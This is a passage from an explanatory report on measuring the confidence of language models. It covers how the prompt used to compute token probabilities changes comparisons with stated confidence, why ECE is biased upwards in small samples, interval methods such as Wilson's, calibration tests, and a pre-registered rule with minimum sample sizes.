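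In the main experiment, Kim and Kang kept each answer's wording, stated confidence and label as correct or wrong the same. They changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probabilities. One version used the bare question followed by "Answer:". Another used the full prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and a probability.

| Signal | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
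|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Within each setting, changing the text moved the gap between stated and token confidence by an average of 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC. The gaps themselves averaged 0.304 and 0.145 after the bare question, so the change was about as large as the difference being measured. The better signal changed in eight of the 20 settings under each metric, counting only cases where the 95% intervals supported the winner both before and after the change of text.

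Token confidence had nearly the same average ECE after the bare question as after the original prompt, but the errors were in opposite directions. After the bare question, it averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. After the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. Which text gave better calibration therefore depended on accuracy. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten settings where the model was right more than half the time, and in none of the settings with lower accuracy.

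The average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and AUROC rose in all 20 settings. A change of scale alone would have left AUROC unchanged, so some right answers must have moved above wrong ones in the ranking. For example, a right answer might go from 0.10 to 0.85 while a wrong one goes from 0.20 to 0.70. Recalibrating the scores after the bare question without changing their order could not produce this improvement.

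Kim and Kang then edited the prompt step by step. Most of the improvement came from an instruction to give only a short answer, which raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when the model's reply began with "Answer:". Asking for a probability had little effect on the ranking. A plausible explanation is that a model given only a question may tend to begin a full sentence, so the probability of a two-word answer depends partly on whether the model would phrase its reply that way.

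The large effect therefore depends on starting from a bare question. When Kim and Kang started from the prompt with the short-answer instruction, changing to the original prompt moved the gap by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and no flip was supported by both intervals. This helps explain why *Calibration Is Not Enough* found most signals robust to changes in wording. Its ten prompts were paraphrases of one another, and all asked for a concise answer. The signals may be stable under small changes to an instruction but still change a good deal when it is missing.

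The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, except in Qwen3.5-9B. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

### Other choices that change the comparison

The grading rule can change a calibration comparison because it changes measured accuracy. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), ten models had an average accuracy of 52.3% on one multilingual test under exact match and 65.8% when a language model judged the answers. Kim and Kang found that switching to exact match lowered accuracy by about 11 points. The switch moved the ECE gap between token confidence and stated confidence by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original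 prompt. After the bare question, token confidence was mostly too low and stated confidence too high, so lower accuracy improved the ECE of token confidence and worsened that of stated confidence. After the original prompt, both were too high, and both ECEs worsened by about the same amount.

A recalibration function is also specific to the prompt used to fit it. Kim and Kang fitted functions to token confidence measured after one prompt text, then applied them to confidence in the same answers measured after another. In all 20 settings, this gave a worse Brier score than fitting and testing with the same text. With isotonic regression, the mismatch raised the Brier score by an average of 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other, a large increase given that the matched scores were below 0.20.

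Stated confidence has a similar weakness when a model rates a supplied answer. On TriviaQA, models gave one accepted form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all four data sets, they gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's. These preferences could affect Yang and colleagues' shared-pool comparison, because each model rates both its own reply and its competitor's.

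### A reporting checklist

Kim and Kang turned these results into a checklist for comparisons of stated and token confidence.

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompt that produced the answer | The full prompt and how the model selected its tokens |
| Answer behind the score | Confirmation that token confidence and the label both refer to the model's own answer |
| Text before the answer | The full text used when computing token probabilities, including the chat formatting and where the answer begins |
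| Combining tokens | The formula, such as a product or a geometric mean |
| Grading | The rule for correctness and the answer format |
| Metrics | A ranking metric such as AUROC alongside ECE |
| ECE calculation | The estimator and its bins |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the gap on the same answers, naming a better signal only where the intervals exclude zero |
| Supplied answers | The source and exact wording of any answer the model did not write itself |

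Published work often omits some of this. Kim and Kang examined 15 comparisons from 12 earlier studies and found that 11 of the comparisons included the text used to obtain the token-based or sampling-based signal. They chose the studies specifically for this examination, so the count doesn't estimate how common the omission is.

No single text is a neutral baseline for token confidence, so the right test depends on how the score will be used. If a system uses the score to decide whether to show its own answer, the evaluator should compute the score under the prompt the system uses to produce that answer. If the score is for checking answers from another source, the evaluator should test it on answers from that source.

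The checklist covers two signals from one model. A comparison between models also needs each model's accuracy on the same questions, and its average confidence on right answers and on wrong answers separately. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the model with the lower ECE was less confident in its wrong answers or gave fewer of them.

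## What goes wrong with few cases

The running example has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17, an AUROC of 0.604 and three false-highs among ten high-confidence answers. With only 20 answers, chance makes all three figures uncertain, and another 20 questions of the same kind would give different ones. Chance also pushes ECE upwards, so even a perfectly calibrated system looks miscalibrated.

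### Why ECE comes out too high

Suppose the system in the example were perfectly calibrated, so that in the long run 90% of its answers at 0.9 were right, 60% at 0.6, and 30% at 0.3. Out of ten answers at 0.9, exactly nine would be correct only 39% of the time. If eight or ten were correct, the gap would be 0.1. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling.

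Their average size can be worked out exactly. For *n* independent answers at confidence *c*, the number of correct answers *X* follows a binomial distribution, and its average distance from the expected number *nc* is

E|*X* − *nc*| = 2*m* × C(*n*, *m*) × *c*^*m* × (1 − *c*)^(*n*−*m*+1)

where *m* is the smallest whole number above *nc*, and C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* answers from *n*. For ten answers at 0.9, *m* is 10 and the formula gives 20 × 0.9^10 × 0.1 = 0.70 answers, an average gap of 0.07.

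| Confidence | Answers | Average distance from expected count | Average gap if calibrated | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The distances add up to 2.43 answers out of 20, so a perfectly calibrated system would have an average ECE of 0.12. It would have a 21% chance of an ECE at least as high as the observed 0.17.

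Subtracting 0.12 from 0.17 would not give the true error, because the bias depends on how large the true gaps are. If answers given with 0.9 confidence are really right 70% of the time, chance moves the measured gap both above and below 0.2, and the two effects nearly cancel. The average measured gap for ten answers is then 0.206, so the bias is 0.006 instead of 0.07. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues also found that the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models.

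For larger groups, the average chance gap is about 0.8 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*), so ten times as many answers reduce it to about a third. A calibrated system with the same mix of confidence values would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on 200 answers and 0.012 on 2,000. This dependence on the number of answers distorts comparisons between groups of different sizes. With 200 answers in English and 20 in Estonian, a system will probably look worse calibrated in Estonian even if it is perfectly calibrated in both.

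Splitting the same answers into more bins also increases the bias. For 150 answers from a calibrated system, all with confidence close to 0.8, the average ECE is about 0.10 with 15 bins of ten answers and about 0.06 with five bins of 30. But opposite errors can cancel within a wide bin, so using very few bins can make ECE too low. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size.

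### Estimators with less bias

Measuring the bias of an estimator requires knowing the true error, which is unknown for a real model. Roelofs and colleagues therefore built artificial models that resembled real ones. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers, fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidence and another to the accuracy at each confidence level, and generated test sets from these curves. They could then calculate the true error from the curves and compare it with the average estimate over 1,000 simulated test sets.

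Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width. The classifiers' confidence was often close to 1, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and left only a few in the others, where accuracy can differ greatly from confidence by chance.

They also proposed a "sweep" that sets the number of bins from the data. It starts with two bins of equal size and adds one at a time as long as the share of correct answers never falls from one bin to the next. An older "debiased" estimator keeps the number of bins fixed, estimates how much of each gap is noise, and subtracts it. The sweep had less bias on models that resembled the real classifiers, while the debiased estimator had less on perfectly calibrated ones. Both did better than the usual 15 equal-width bins. The sweep is the adaptive estimator described earlier, which was more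 reliable than ordinary ECE for choosing recalibration methods.

The sweep assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this for classifiers trained to maximise the probability of the right label. The assumption is less certain when a language model writes out its confidence as a percentage. In the tenth of steps where Hathidara's agent was most confident, for example, its success rate did not reliably rise with its confidence. If accuracy does fall somewhere, the sweep may stop with too few bins and miss part of the error.

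*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses a debiased estimate based on squared gaps. It takes the squared gap in each bin and subtracts the sum of (outcome − confidence)² over the bin's answers, divided by the square of the number of answers. In the running example, the bin at 0.9 gives 0.04 − 2.50/100 = 0.015. The other two bins each give −0.033, and the weighted total is −0.009, compared with 0.031 before the correction. A true squared error can't be negative. The negative estimate means that the gaps are no larger than chance alone would typically produce, but it isn't evidence that the error is zero, since a real error could easily go undetected with only 20 answers.

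### The same effect in real data

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) show in *The Confidence Trap* how ECE changes with sample size for a language model. They recorded the probabilities a model gave to "he" and "she" or similar pronouns in WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in various occupations. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the pronoun that human annotators considered stereotypical. For DeepSeek-8B, a small open-weight model, they drew 100 random subsets of each size from the 771 sentences.

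| Sentences | Average ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The bias is small, about 0.02 at 50 sentences, as expected for a model this badly calibrated. The spread matters more, because an evaluator with one set of 50 sentences could easily have measured anything from 0.19 to 0.34.

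The spread at 500 looks smaller than it would be for new sentences because any two subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 share many sentences and so give similar results. Dividing 0.0076 by √(1 − 500/771), the usual correction for sampling from a finite list, gives about 0.013.

### AUROC depends on the smaller group

AUROC has no comparable upward bias, but it can be very uncertain. Its precision depends on the numbers of correct and wrong answers separately. The standard formula, from Hanley and McNeil, is

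SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

where *A* is the AUROC, *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). *Q*₁ approximates the chance that two correct answers both rank above the same wrong one, and *Q*₂ the chance that one correct answer ranks above two wrong ones. These terms are needed because the 96 pairs in the running example are not 96 separate pieces of evidence. Each wrong answer appears in 12 of them, so one unusual wrong answer affects all 12.

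With 12 correct answers and eight wrong ones, the standard error is 0.13, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.86. That range includes both a signal worse than guessing and a very good one. The formula doesn't account for ties, and 34 of the pairs are tied, but a calculation from the individual answers that does gives almost the same standard error, 0.125.

Extra correct answers reduce the standard error only slightly when errors are scarce. With 1,000 correct answers and the same eight wrong ones, it would fall only to 0.093, compared with 0.018 for 1,000 answers in the original proportions (600 correct and 400 wrong). The more accurate a system is, the more answers an evaluator has to check to find out whether it is less confident in its wrong answers. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, compared earlier on medical questions, the formula gives standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.05,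 so the difference of 0.087 between their AUROCs could easily be due to chance.

### Intervals for counts

In the running example, three of the ten high-confidence answers are wrong, so the observed error rate is 0.3. The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/10) = 0.145, which gives an interval from 0.02 to 0.58. This method uses a normal approximation and calculates the standard error as if the true error rate were exactly 0.3.

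The Wilson interval instead includes every rate *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, with the standard error computed from *p*. For three false-highs out of ten, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.60, so the true rate could be close to the 10% that a confidence of 0.9 implies, or it could be about 60%. For the two false-lows among four low-confidence answers, the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.85.

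The two methods differ most when there are no errors. The textbook standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and wrongly implies that the error rate is known exactly. A better upper bound is the true error rate *r* at which the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers is 5%. Solving (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *r* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

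| High-confidence answers, none wrong | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

For five answers, 3/*n* gives 60%, so the exact formula is better for very small numbers. Showing that fewer than 1% of high-confidence answers are wrong takes about 300 such answers with no errors. The Jev system made six errors in 819 answers at a confidence of 0.97 or above. The Wilson interval for its error rate is 0.3% to 1.6%, well below the 3% that a confidence of 0.97 implies.

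### How often the intervals contain the truth

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and two studies tested whether common methods achieve this in small evaluations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions, with the model's true accuracy drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the textbook interval for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer.

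The bootstrap also did poorly. It draws many new samples from the observed answers, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For three correct answers out of ten, the Bayesian interval is 0.11 to 0.61, almost the same as Wilson's.

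The newer study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), tested more methods on both simulated and real results. The simulations used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%. For the real data, Arawjo drew small samples from larger benchmarks and treated the result on the full benchmark as the true value.

| Questions | Bootstrap, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Bootstrap, real | Wilson, real |
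|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% | 86% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The bootstrap did much worse on the simulated data because many of the simulated rates were extreme. If 2% of answers are wrong, a sample of 15 contains no errors 74% of the time. Every bootstrap sample drawn from it then contains no errors either, so the interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 0%. False-high rates in a good system should be close to zero, so the simulated results are more relevant to anyone who counts false highs. Someone who evaluates a mostly accurate system on moderately hard questions may never encounter this problem.

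Comparisons between two systems on the same questions had a similar problem. In simulations, the bootstrap interval for the difference in pass rates contained the true difference 63% of the time with 15 questions and 89% of the time with 100. Bonett and Price's interval, which is designed for paired yes/no results, contained it 99% and 97% of the time.

Neither study tested intervals for ECE, where the bootstrap has another weakness. The observed ECE already includes gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance, and resampling adds more. In the running example, resamples that keep the same number of answers at each confidence level have an average ECE of 0.21, compared with the observed 0.17. An interval taken directly from those resamples is therefore too high, and it will almost never include zero even for a perfectly calibrated system. The extra bias is small when there are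 thousands of answers and the calibration error is large.

An evaluator with few human-checked answers can use a language model as a judge to check thousands more. This narrows the intervals but does not remove the judge's systematic errors. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human-checked answers to correct the judge's estimate. Suppose the judge marks 80% of 1,000 answers as correct. On a random sample of 50 that people also checked, the judge marks 82% as correct and people mark 74%. The simplest form of the method subtracts this eight-point difference from 80%, giving a corrected accuracy of 72%.

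Most of the uncertainty in that correction comes from the 50 human-checked answers, which limits the gain. Arawjo estimates that when the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4, adding the judge gives about the same precision as having 1.5 times as many human labels. Arawjo tested the correction for averages and for differences between groups, but not for ECE.

### What a test of calibration can do

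A statistical test of calibration measures how surprising the data would be if the system were perfectly calibrated. In the example at the start of this section, a calibrated system would have an ECE of 0.17 or more 21% of the time, so the test doesn't reject calibration at the usual 5% threshold.

That result is weak evidence that the system is calibrated. With these 20 confidence values, the test rejects calibration only if the ECE is at least 0.23. If the system's true accuracies were 70%, 50% and 50%, its true calibration error would be 0.17. The test would detect this serious miscalibration in only 38% of new sets of 20 answers.

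Lee and colleagues also write that a test can find significant evidence of miscalibration but can't establish that a model is calibrated. They add that, until such evidence appears, people may use the classifier as if it were calibrated. That advice is reasonable if the test would probably have detected any error large enough to matter, but it would be poor advice after 20 answers.

Different tests can also give different results on the same data. The earlier test on the number of false-highs gave a probability of 7%, while the exact test on the Calibrated Size Ratio gave 4.2%, just below the usual 5% threshold. Both are designed to detect overconfident errors, whereas the ECE test covers gaps in either direction at every confidence level and is less sensitive to any particular gap. An evaluator who tries all three and reports the lowest figure will reject calibrated systems more than 5%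 of the time, so it is better to choose the test when planning the evaluation.

Detecting smaller calibration errors takes many more answers. Roelofs and colleagues simulated systems whose confidence was spread evenly from 0 to 1 and used a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. With fewer than 500 answers, the test reliably detected only calibration errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of two points took more than 10,000 answers. These figures are for root-mean-square calibration error and would differ for other distributions of confidence.

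Some miscalibration also can't be reliably detected with any sample size. Suppose a system's confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and is 0.1 too high on one tiny interval, 0.1 too low on the next, and so on across the scale. The true calibration error is 0.1. But hardly any two answers fall in the same tiny interval, and averaging over wider intervals cancels the errors. A larger sample can reveal this pattern, but there is always a finer one it would miss. Lee and colleagues prove that reliable detection is impossible if the evaluator assumes only that the error changes continuously with confidence. It becomes possible if there is also a limit on how quickly the error can change between nearby confidence values.

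Their test, T-Cal, computes the debiased squared error with several bin widths and rejects calibration if the error at any width is larger than a calibrated system would be likely to produce. Trying several widths means the user doesn't need to know in advance how smooth the curve is, but it makes the test slightly less sensitive. They prove that, apart from this small loss, no other test can detect substantially smaller errors in the worst case.

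The impossibility result matters little for signals that take only a few values, such as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, because each value collects many answers as the sample grows, and classical tests then work. For continuous signals, such as the output of a probe, the assumption that accuracy changes smoothly with the signal can't be fully checked from the data. The assumption is usually plausible, since there is rarely a reason for answers at 0.801 and 0.802 to have very different accuracies.

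*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by measuring the "distance to calibration", the smallest average change in the confidence values that would make them perfectly calibrated. Suppose a system gives confidence 0.51 to half of its answers, all correct, and 0.49 to the other half, all wrong. Its ECE is 0.49, because each confidence value differs by 0.49 from the accuracy of the answers that received it. But changing every value to 0.5 would make the system perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01. By this measure, the finely alternating pattern above is also nearly calibrated, so no test has to detect it.

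The smallest distance from perfect calibration that a test can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so detecting a distance half as large takes about four times as many answers. Hu and colleagues prove that for several common measures, including binned versions of ECE, the required number grows at least about as fast as the error to the power −2.5, so halving the error takes nearly six times as many. The test needs fewer answers because it addresses an easier question. Someone who wants to know whether 80% of the answers given a confidence of exactly 0.8 are correct still needs the ordinary calibration error.

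In very large samples, tests have the opposite problem, because they can reject a system for an error of half a percentage point that no user would notice. Hu and colleagues also define a "tolerant" test for this purpose, which must accept systems whose distance from perfect calibration is below one threshold and reject those above a larger one. Before running it, an evaluator must decide how much miscalibration is acceptable.

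### Repeated attempts at the same task

The calculations above assume that the answers are independent. Ten attempts at the same task usually aren't, because a model that misunderstands the task once will probably misunderstand it again. If every task has *m* attempts and the outcomes of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* rows carry about as much information about accuracy as

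*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent rows. With 20 tasks, ten attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 rows are worth about 36. More attempts at the same 20 tasks could never raise this above 40, while another 20 tasks would double it.

Dependence between answers also increases the upward bias of ECE. Suppose the ten answers at 0.9 in the running example were five attempts at each of two tasks, and that attempts at the same task always succeeded or failed together. The average gap for a calibrated system would then be 0.16 instead of 0.07. A test that treated the ten answers as independent would reject calibrated systems far too often.

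The usual remedy is to resample whole tasks. If there are 20 tasks, the evaluator draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the metric using every attempt at each task drawn. The evaluator repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the spread of the results reflects how much the metric would change with different tasks.

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence of seven language models that graded students' science answers. They computed intervals for ECE and the Brier score by resampling students, keeping all of a student's answers together. The ECE intervals had a median width of 0.021, which is narrow compared with the difference in average ECE between stated confidence (0.166) and agreement among five samples (0.229).

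These intervals estimate how the results would vary if other students answered the same questions. One of the three data sets has 8,392 responses but only four questions, and resampling students can't show how the results would change with new questions. The right unit to resample is whatever will be new when people use the system. For a teacher who wants to use the grader on next year's exam, that includes the questions, and four questions provide very little information about how results vary between them.

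Resampling whole tasks does not solve the problem of having few tasks. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with several questions on each topic, as in reading tests with several questions about one passage. In small samples, the textbook interval contained the true accuracy too rarely, even with a standard correction for grouping. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate produced intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as intended at every sample size. That model gives an interval for accuracy, so an evaluator who wants one for ECE or AUROC from a few tasks has no equally well-tested method.

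## A written rule that can return insufficient evidence

A metric will nearly always produce a number, even if the signal has no probability scale or the table of answers has only 20 rows. A rule written before the results arrive can keep such numbers out of a report. For each metric, the rule returns one of four verdicts: pass, fail, not applicable or insufficient evidence. "Not applicable" means the signal doesn't have the meaning the metric requires, so checking more answers wouldn't help. "Insufficient evidence" means the metric suits the signal, but the checked cases are too few or too one-sided.

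### Matching metrics to signals

| Metric | Claimed probability | Raw score with an order only | Ordered labels | Yes/no act | Count that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | Yes | No | No | No | All answers |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Yes | No | No | No | All answers, and the number at each confidence level |
| Brier score, logarithmic score, ECUAS, Calibrated Size Ratio | Yes | No | No | No | All answers |
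| AUROC | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone checks the withheld answers | Correct or wrong answers, whichever are rarer |
| Rank-calibration error | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone checks the withheld answers | All answers, and the number in each bin |
| Error rate at a given coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only at the coverage the system chose | Answers kept |
| False-high rate (wrong answers among the high ones) | Yes | With a cut-off chosen on other answers | Yes | Yes | High-confidence answers |
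| False-low rate (correct answers among the low ones) | Yes | With a cut-off chosen on other answers | Yes | If someone checks the withheld answers | Low-confidence answers |

Once an engineer recalibrates a raw score, it moves to the first column. If the documentation assigns probabilities to the labels, an evaluator can check the labels against those probabilities.

The number of cases needed depends on the measure, as the last column shows. A set of 1,000 answers with 12 errors is large enough to estimate a signed gap well, but it has too few errors for a precise AUROC. If only 15 of the 1,000 answers have high confidence, the set also contains little evidence about false-highs.

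### The steps

Before checking any answers, the evaluator writes down what the confidence values mean, what counts as one task, how to check an answer, and which metrics and cut-offs to use. The plan also gives the number of tasks and a margin for each metric. The margin is the worst value that the evaluator would accept, such as a false-high rate of 20%. The rule then has five steps for each metric:

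1. Identify the signal, and confirm from the procedure that each confidence value and each outcome refer to the same answer.
2. If the metric doesn't fit the signal, return "not applicable" and stop.
3. Count the cases in the last column of the table, treating repeated attempts at one task as one task. Count the answers without a readable confidence value as well.
4. Compute a 95% interval for the metric.
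5. Compare the interval with the margin. Return "pass" if the whole interval is on the acceptable side and the count reaches the planned minimum. Return "fail" if the whole interval is on the unacceptable side. Otherwise, return "insufficient evidence".

Step 4 can use the Wilson interval for rates and the standard error from Hanley and McNeil's formula for AUROC. If there are several attempts at each task, the evaluator resamples whole tasks instead. ECE has no well-tested interval for small samples, but the evaluator can build a cautious one when the confidence signal takes only a few values. For each value, the Wilson interval for the share correct gives the smallest and largest possible gap between confidence and the share correct. Averaging these gaps, weighted by the share of answers at each value, gives lower and upper limits for ECE. With three values, each Wilson interval has to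 be a 98.3% interval for all three to hold together about 95% of the time.

Each metric gets its own verdict, so the same answers can produce different verdicts. GPT-5.5's 108 medical answers, mentioned earlier, were all correct and had an average confidence of 0.786. The verdict for AUROC is "insufficient evidence" because there are no wrong answers to compare with the correct ones. But the Wilson interval for accuracy starts at 0.966, so the model was underconfident by at least 0.18 on average and would fail any reasonable margin for the signed gap.

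In the agent-training study, Hathidara called the results on WebShop, a simulated shop, inconclusive because too few tasks had both a success and a failure. The pooled AUROC was 0.825 before training and 0.877 after, but the intervals overlapped. The same problem affected a larger model in the household simulation ALFWorld, where six tasks had mixed outcomes before training and seven after, so Hathidara declined to estimate the change within tasks for that model.

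### Scores computed from missing data

Without such a rule, software can give a perfect score to a file that contains no confidence values. According to reliability-eval's *Calibration*, a guide to an evaluation toolkit, the toolkit returns an ECE of 0 if no answer has a confidence value, and the guide defines an ECE of 0 as perfect calibration. For the Brier score, the toolkit instead returns "null" (no value), which is the right result for both metrics.

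The guide also describes an ECE above 0.15 as generally poor, without mentioning the number of answers. With the mix of confidence values in the running example, a perfectly calibrated system would score above 0.15 on at least 21% of sets of 20 answers. The guide suggests the share of sampled replies that agree as an alternative to stated confidence. A user could compute ECE from these shares even though the metric doesn't fit them. For this reason, someone who knows the procedure has to carry out the first two steps of the rule.

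Confidence that is missing from only some answers is harder to notice. Many evaluations drop the answers that lack a readable value, as reliability-eval does. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also computed accuracy on all responses but confidence metrics only on those with a valid confidence score. One of its results shows how much this can matter. After training in mathematics, Qwen3-8B solved 85.2% of 500 problems when prompted to state its confidence. Its average confidence was 0.997 and its ECE was 0.059.

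Those three figures can't all come from the same set of answers. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.145, so the reported ECE must come from a more accurate subset, in which at least 93.8% of the answers were correct. Since overall accuracy was 85.2%, at least 9% of the 500 answers must have lacked a readable confidence, and those answers were wrong more often than the rest. Leaving them out makes the signal look better calibrated than it would if the model had stated the same near-certainty about every answer.

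Filling in a default value causes a different distortion. Hathidara's software replaced missing values with 0.5, as in the ALFWorld runs described earlier. In the recorded WebShop runs, only 8% of the untrained model's outputs contained a readable confidence, so its AUROC of 0.502 reflected the default far more than the model. Dropping the missing values would not have made the comparison reliable, because only two of the remaining 265 steps came from successful attempts.

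Suppose the three wrong answers at 0.9 in the running example had no readable confidence. Dropping them changes the false-high rate from three in ten to zero in seven and lowers ECE from 0.17 to 0.12. Replacing the missing values with 0.5 also removes all the false-highs.

An evaluator should therefore report how many answers had no readable confidence, what the software did with them and how many were correct. A simple check is to compute the metric twice, once with the missing values set as favourably as possible and once as unfavourably as possible. In this example, the false-high rate would be 0 out of 7 in the first case and 3 out of 10 in the second. If the two calculations lead to different verdicts, the result is "insufficient evidence".

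Very small samples can also make results look far more precise than they are. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) describes a medical study that tested a model on data with a single event (an occurrence of the predicted outcome). The study reported a ranking score equivalent to an AUROC of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.00. Another study reported 0.95, with an interval from 0.91 to 0.99, based on eight deaths.

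Arawjo's evalstats toolkit reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, and it applies the same limit to the human labels used to correct a language-model judge. Arawjo chose 15 partly because, at that size, it became hardest to control false positives without losing the ability to detect real differences. The methods become usable at 15 cases, but the results can still be very imprecise. If five of 15 high-confidence answers are wrong, the Wilson interval for the false-high rate runs from 0.15 to 0.58.

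### Minimum counts from the precision wanted

An evaluator can calculate a minimum by deciding how precise the result has to be. To estimate a rate near *p* to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a false-high rate near 0.3 and a precision of 0.10, this gives 3.84 × 0.21/0.01 = 81 high-confidence answers. To get that many, the evaluator has to check about 162 answers if half of the system's answers have high confidence, and about 810 if one in ten do.

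| Aim | Minimum |
|---|---|
| False-high rate near 0.3, to within 0.10 | 81 high-confidence answers |
| False-high rate near 0.3, to within 0.05 | 323 high-confidence answers |
| AUROC near 0.7, standard error of 0.05 | 55 correct and 55 wrong answers |
| AUROC near 0.7, standard error of 0.025 | 217 correct and 217 wrong answers |
| Calibration error below 0.05, for a calibrated system with the running example's mix | About 1,200 answers |

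The AUROC figures come from Hanley and McNeil's formula with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, but the numbers can differ. For example, 30 wrong answers and 101 correct ones give the same standard error of 0.05. With fewer than 20 wrong answers, no number of correct ones is enough to reach that standard error. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the evaluator needs about 430 answers. The calibration figure uses the cautious interval described above and assumes that the observed shares of correct answers exactly match the stated confidence, so the number would be somewhat higher in practice.

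The rule can return "insufficient evidence" even when the interval is narrow, if the true false-high rate is close to the margin. Suppose the true rate is 0.30 and the margin is 0.20. With 81 high-confidence answers, the interval extends about 0.10 either way, which is the distance between the true rate and the margin. The rule would return "fail" in slightly more than half of such evaluations and "insufficient evidence" in nearly all the others. Raising the chance of a "fail" to 80% takes about 140 high-confidence answers. An evaluator who expects a result close to the margin should plan for this larger number.

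### Fixed floors in clinical prediction

Researchers who test clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of an outcome such as death, have worked on the same problem for two decades. In *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005) calculated how many events (patients who had the outcome) a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting particular faults in a model. They needed 111 events to detect predictions that were on average 1.5 times too high on the odds scale, and 81 to 106 to detect a fall in AUROC from 0.83 to 0.73. They therefore suggested a minimum of 100 events and 100 non-events, and warned that some questions would require many more.

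Their floor has some basis, but it depends on the size of those faults. In the running example, a confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9, while the observed 70% means odds of 2.3. The confidence is almost four times too high on the odds scale, so a test could detect that fault with far fewer cases. A test with 100 of each could miss a smaller fault.

Collins and colleagues examined the question by applying six published models for heart disease and diabetes to the real records of more than two million UK patients. They treated the results on the full database as the truth, then drew 10,000 samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 events to 1,000. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more, partly because the confidence intervals for ranking contained the true value as often as intended only with about 200 events or more. For one heart-disease model, even samples with 1,000 events did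 not fully show how much it overestimated the highest risks.

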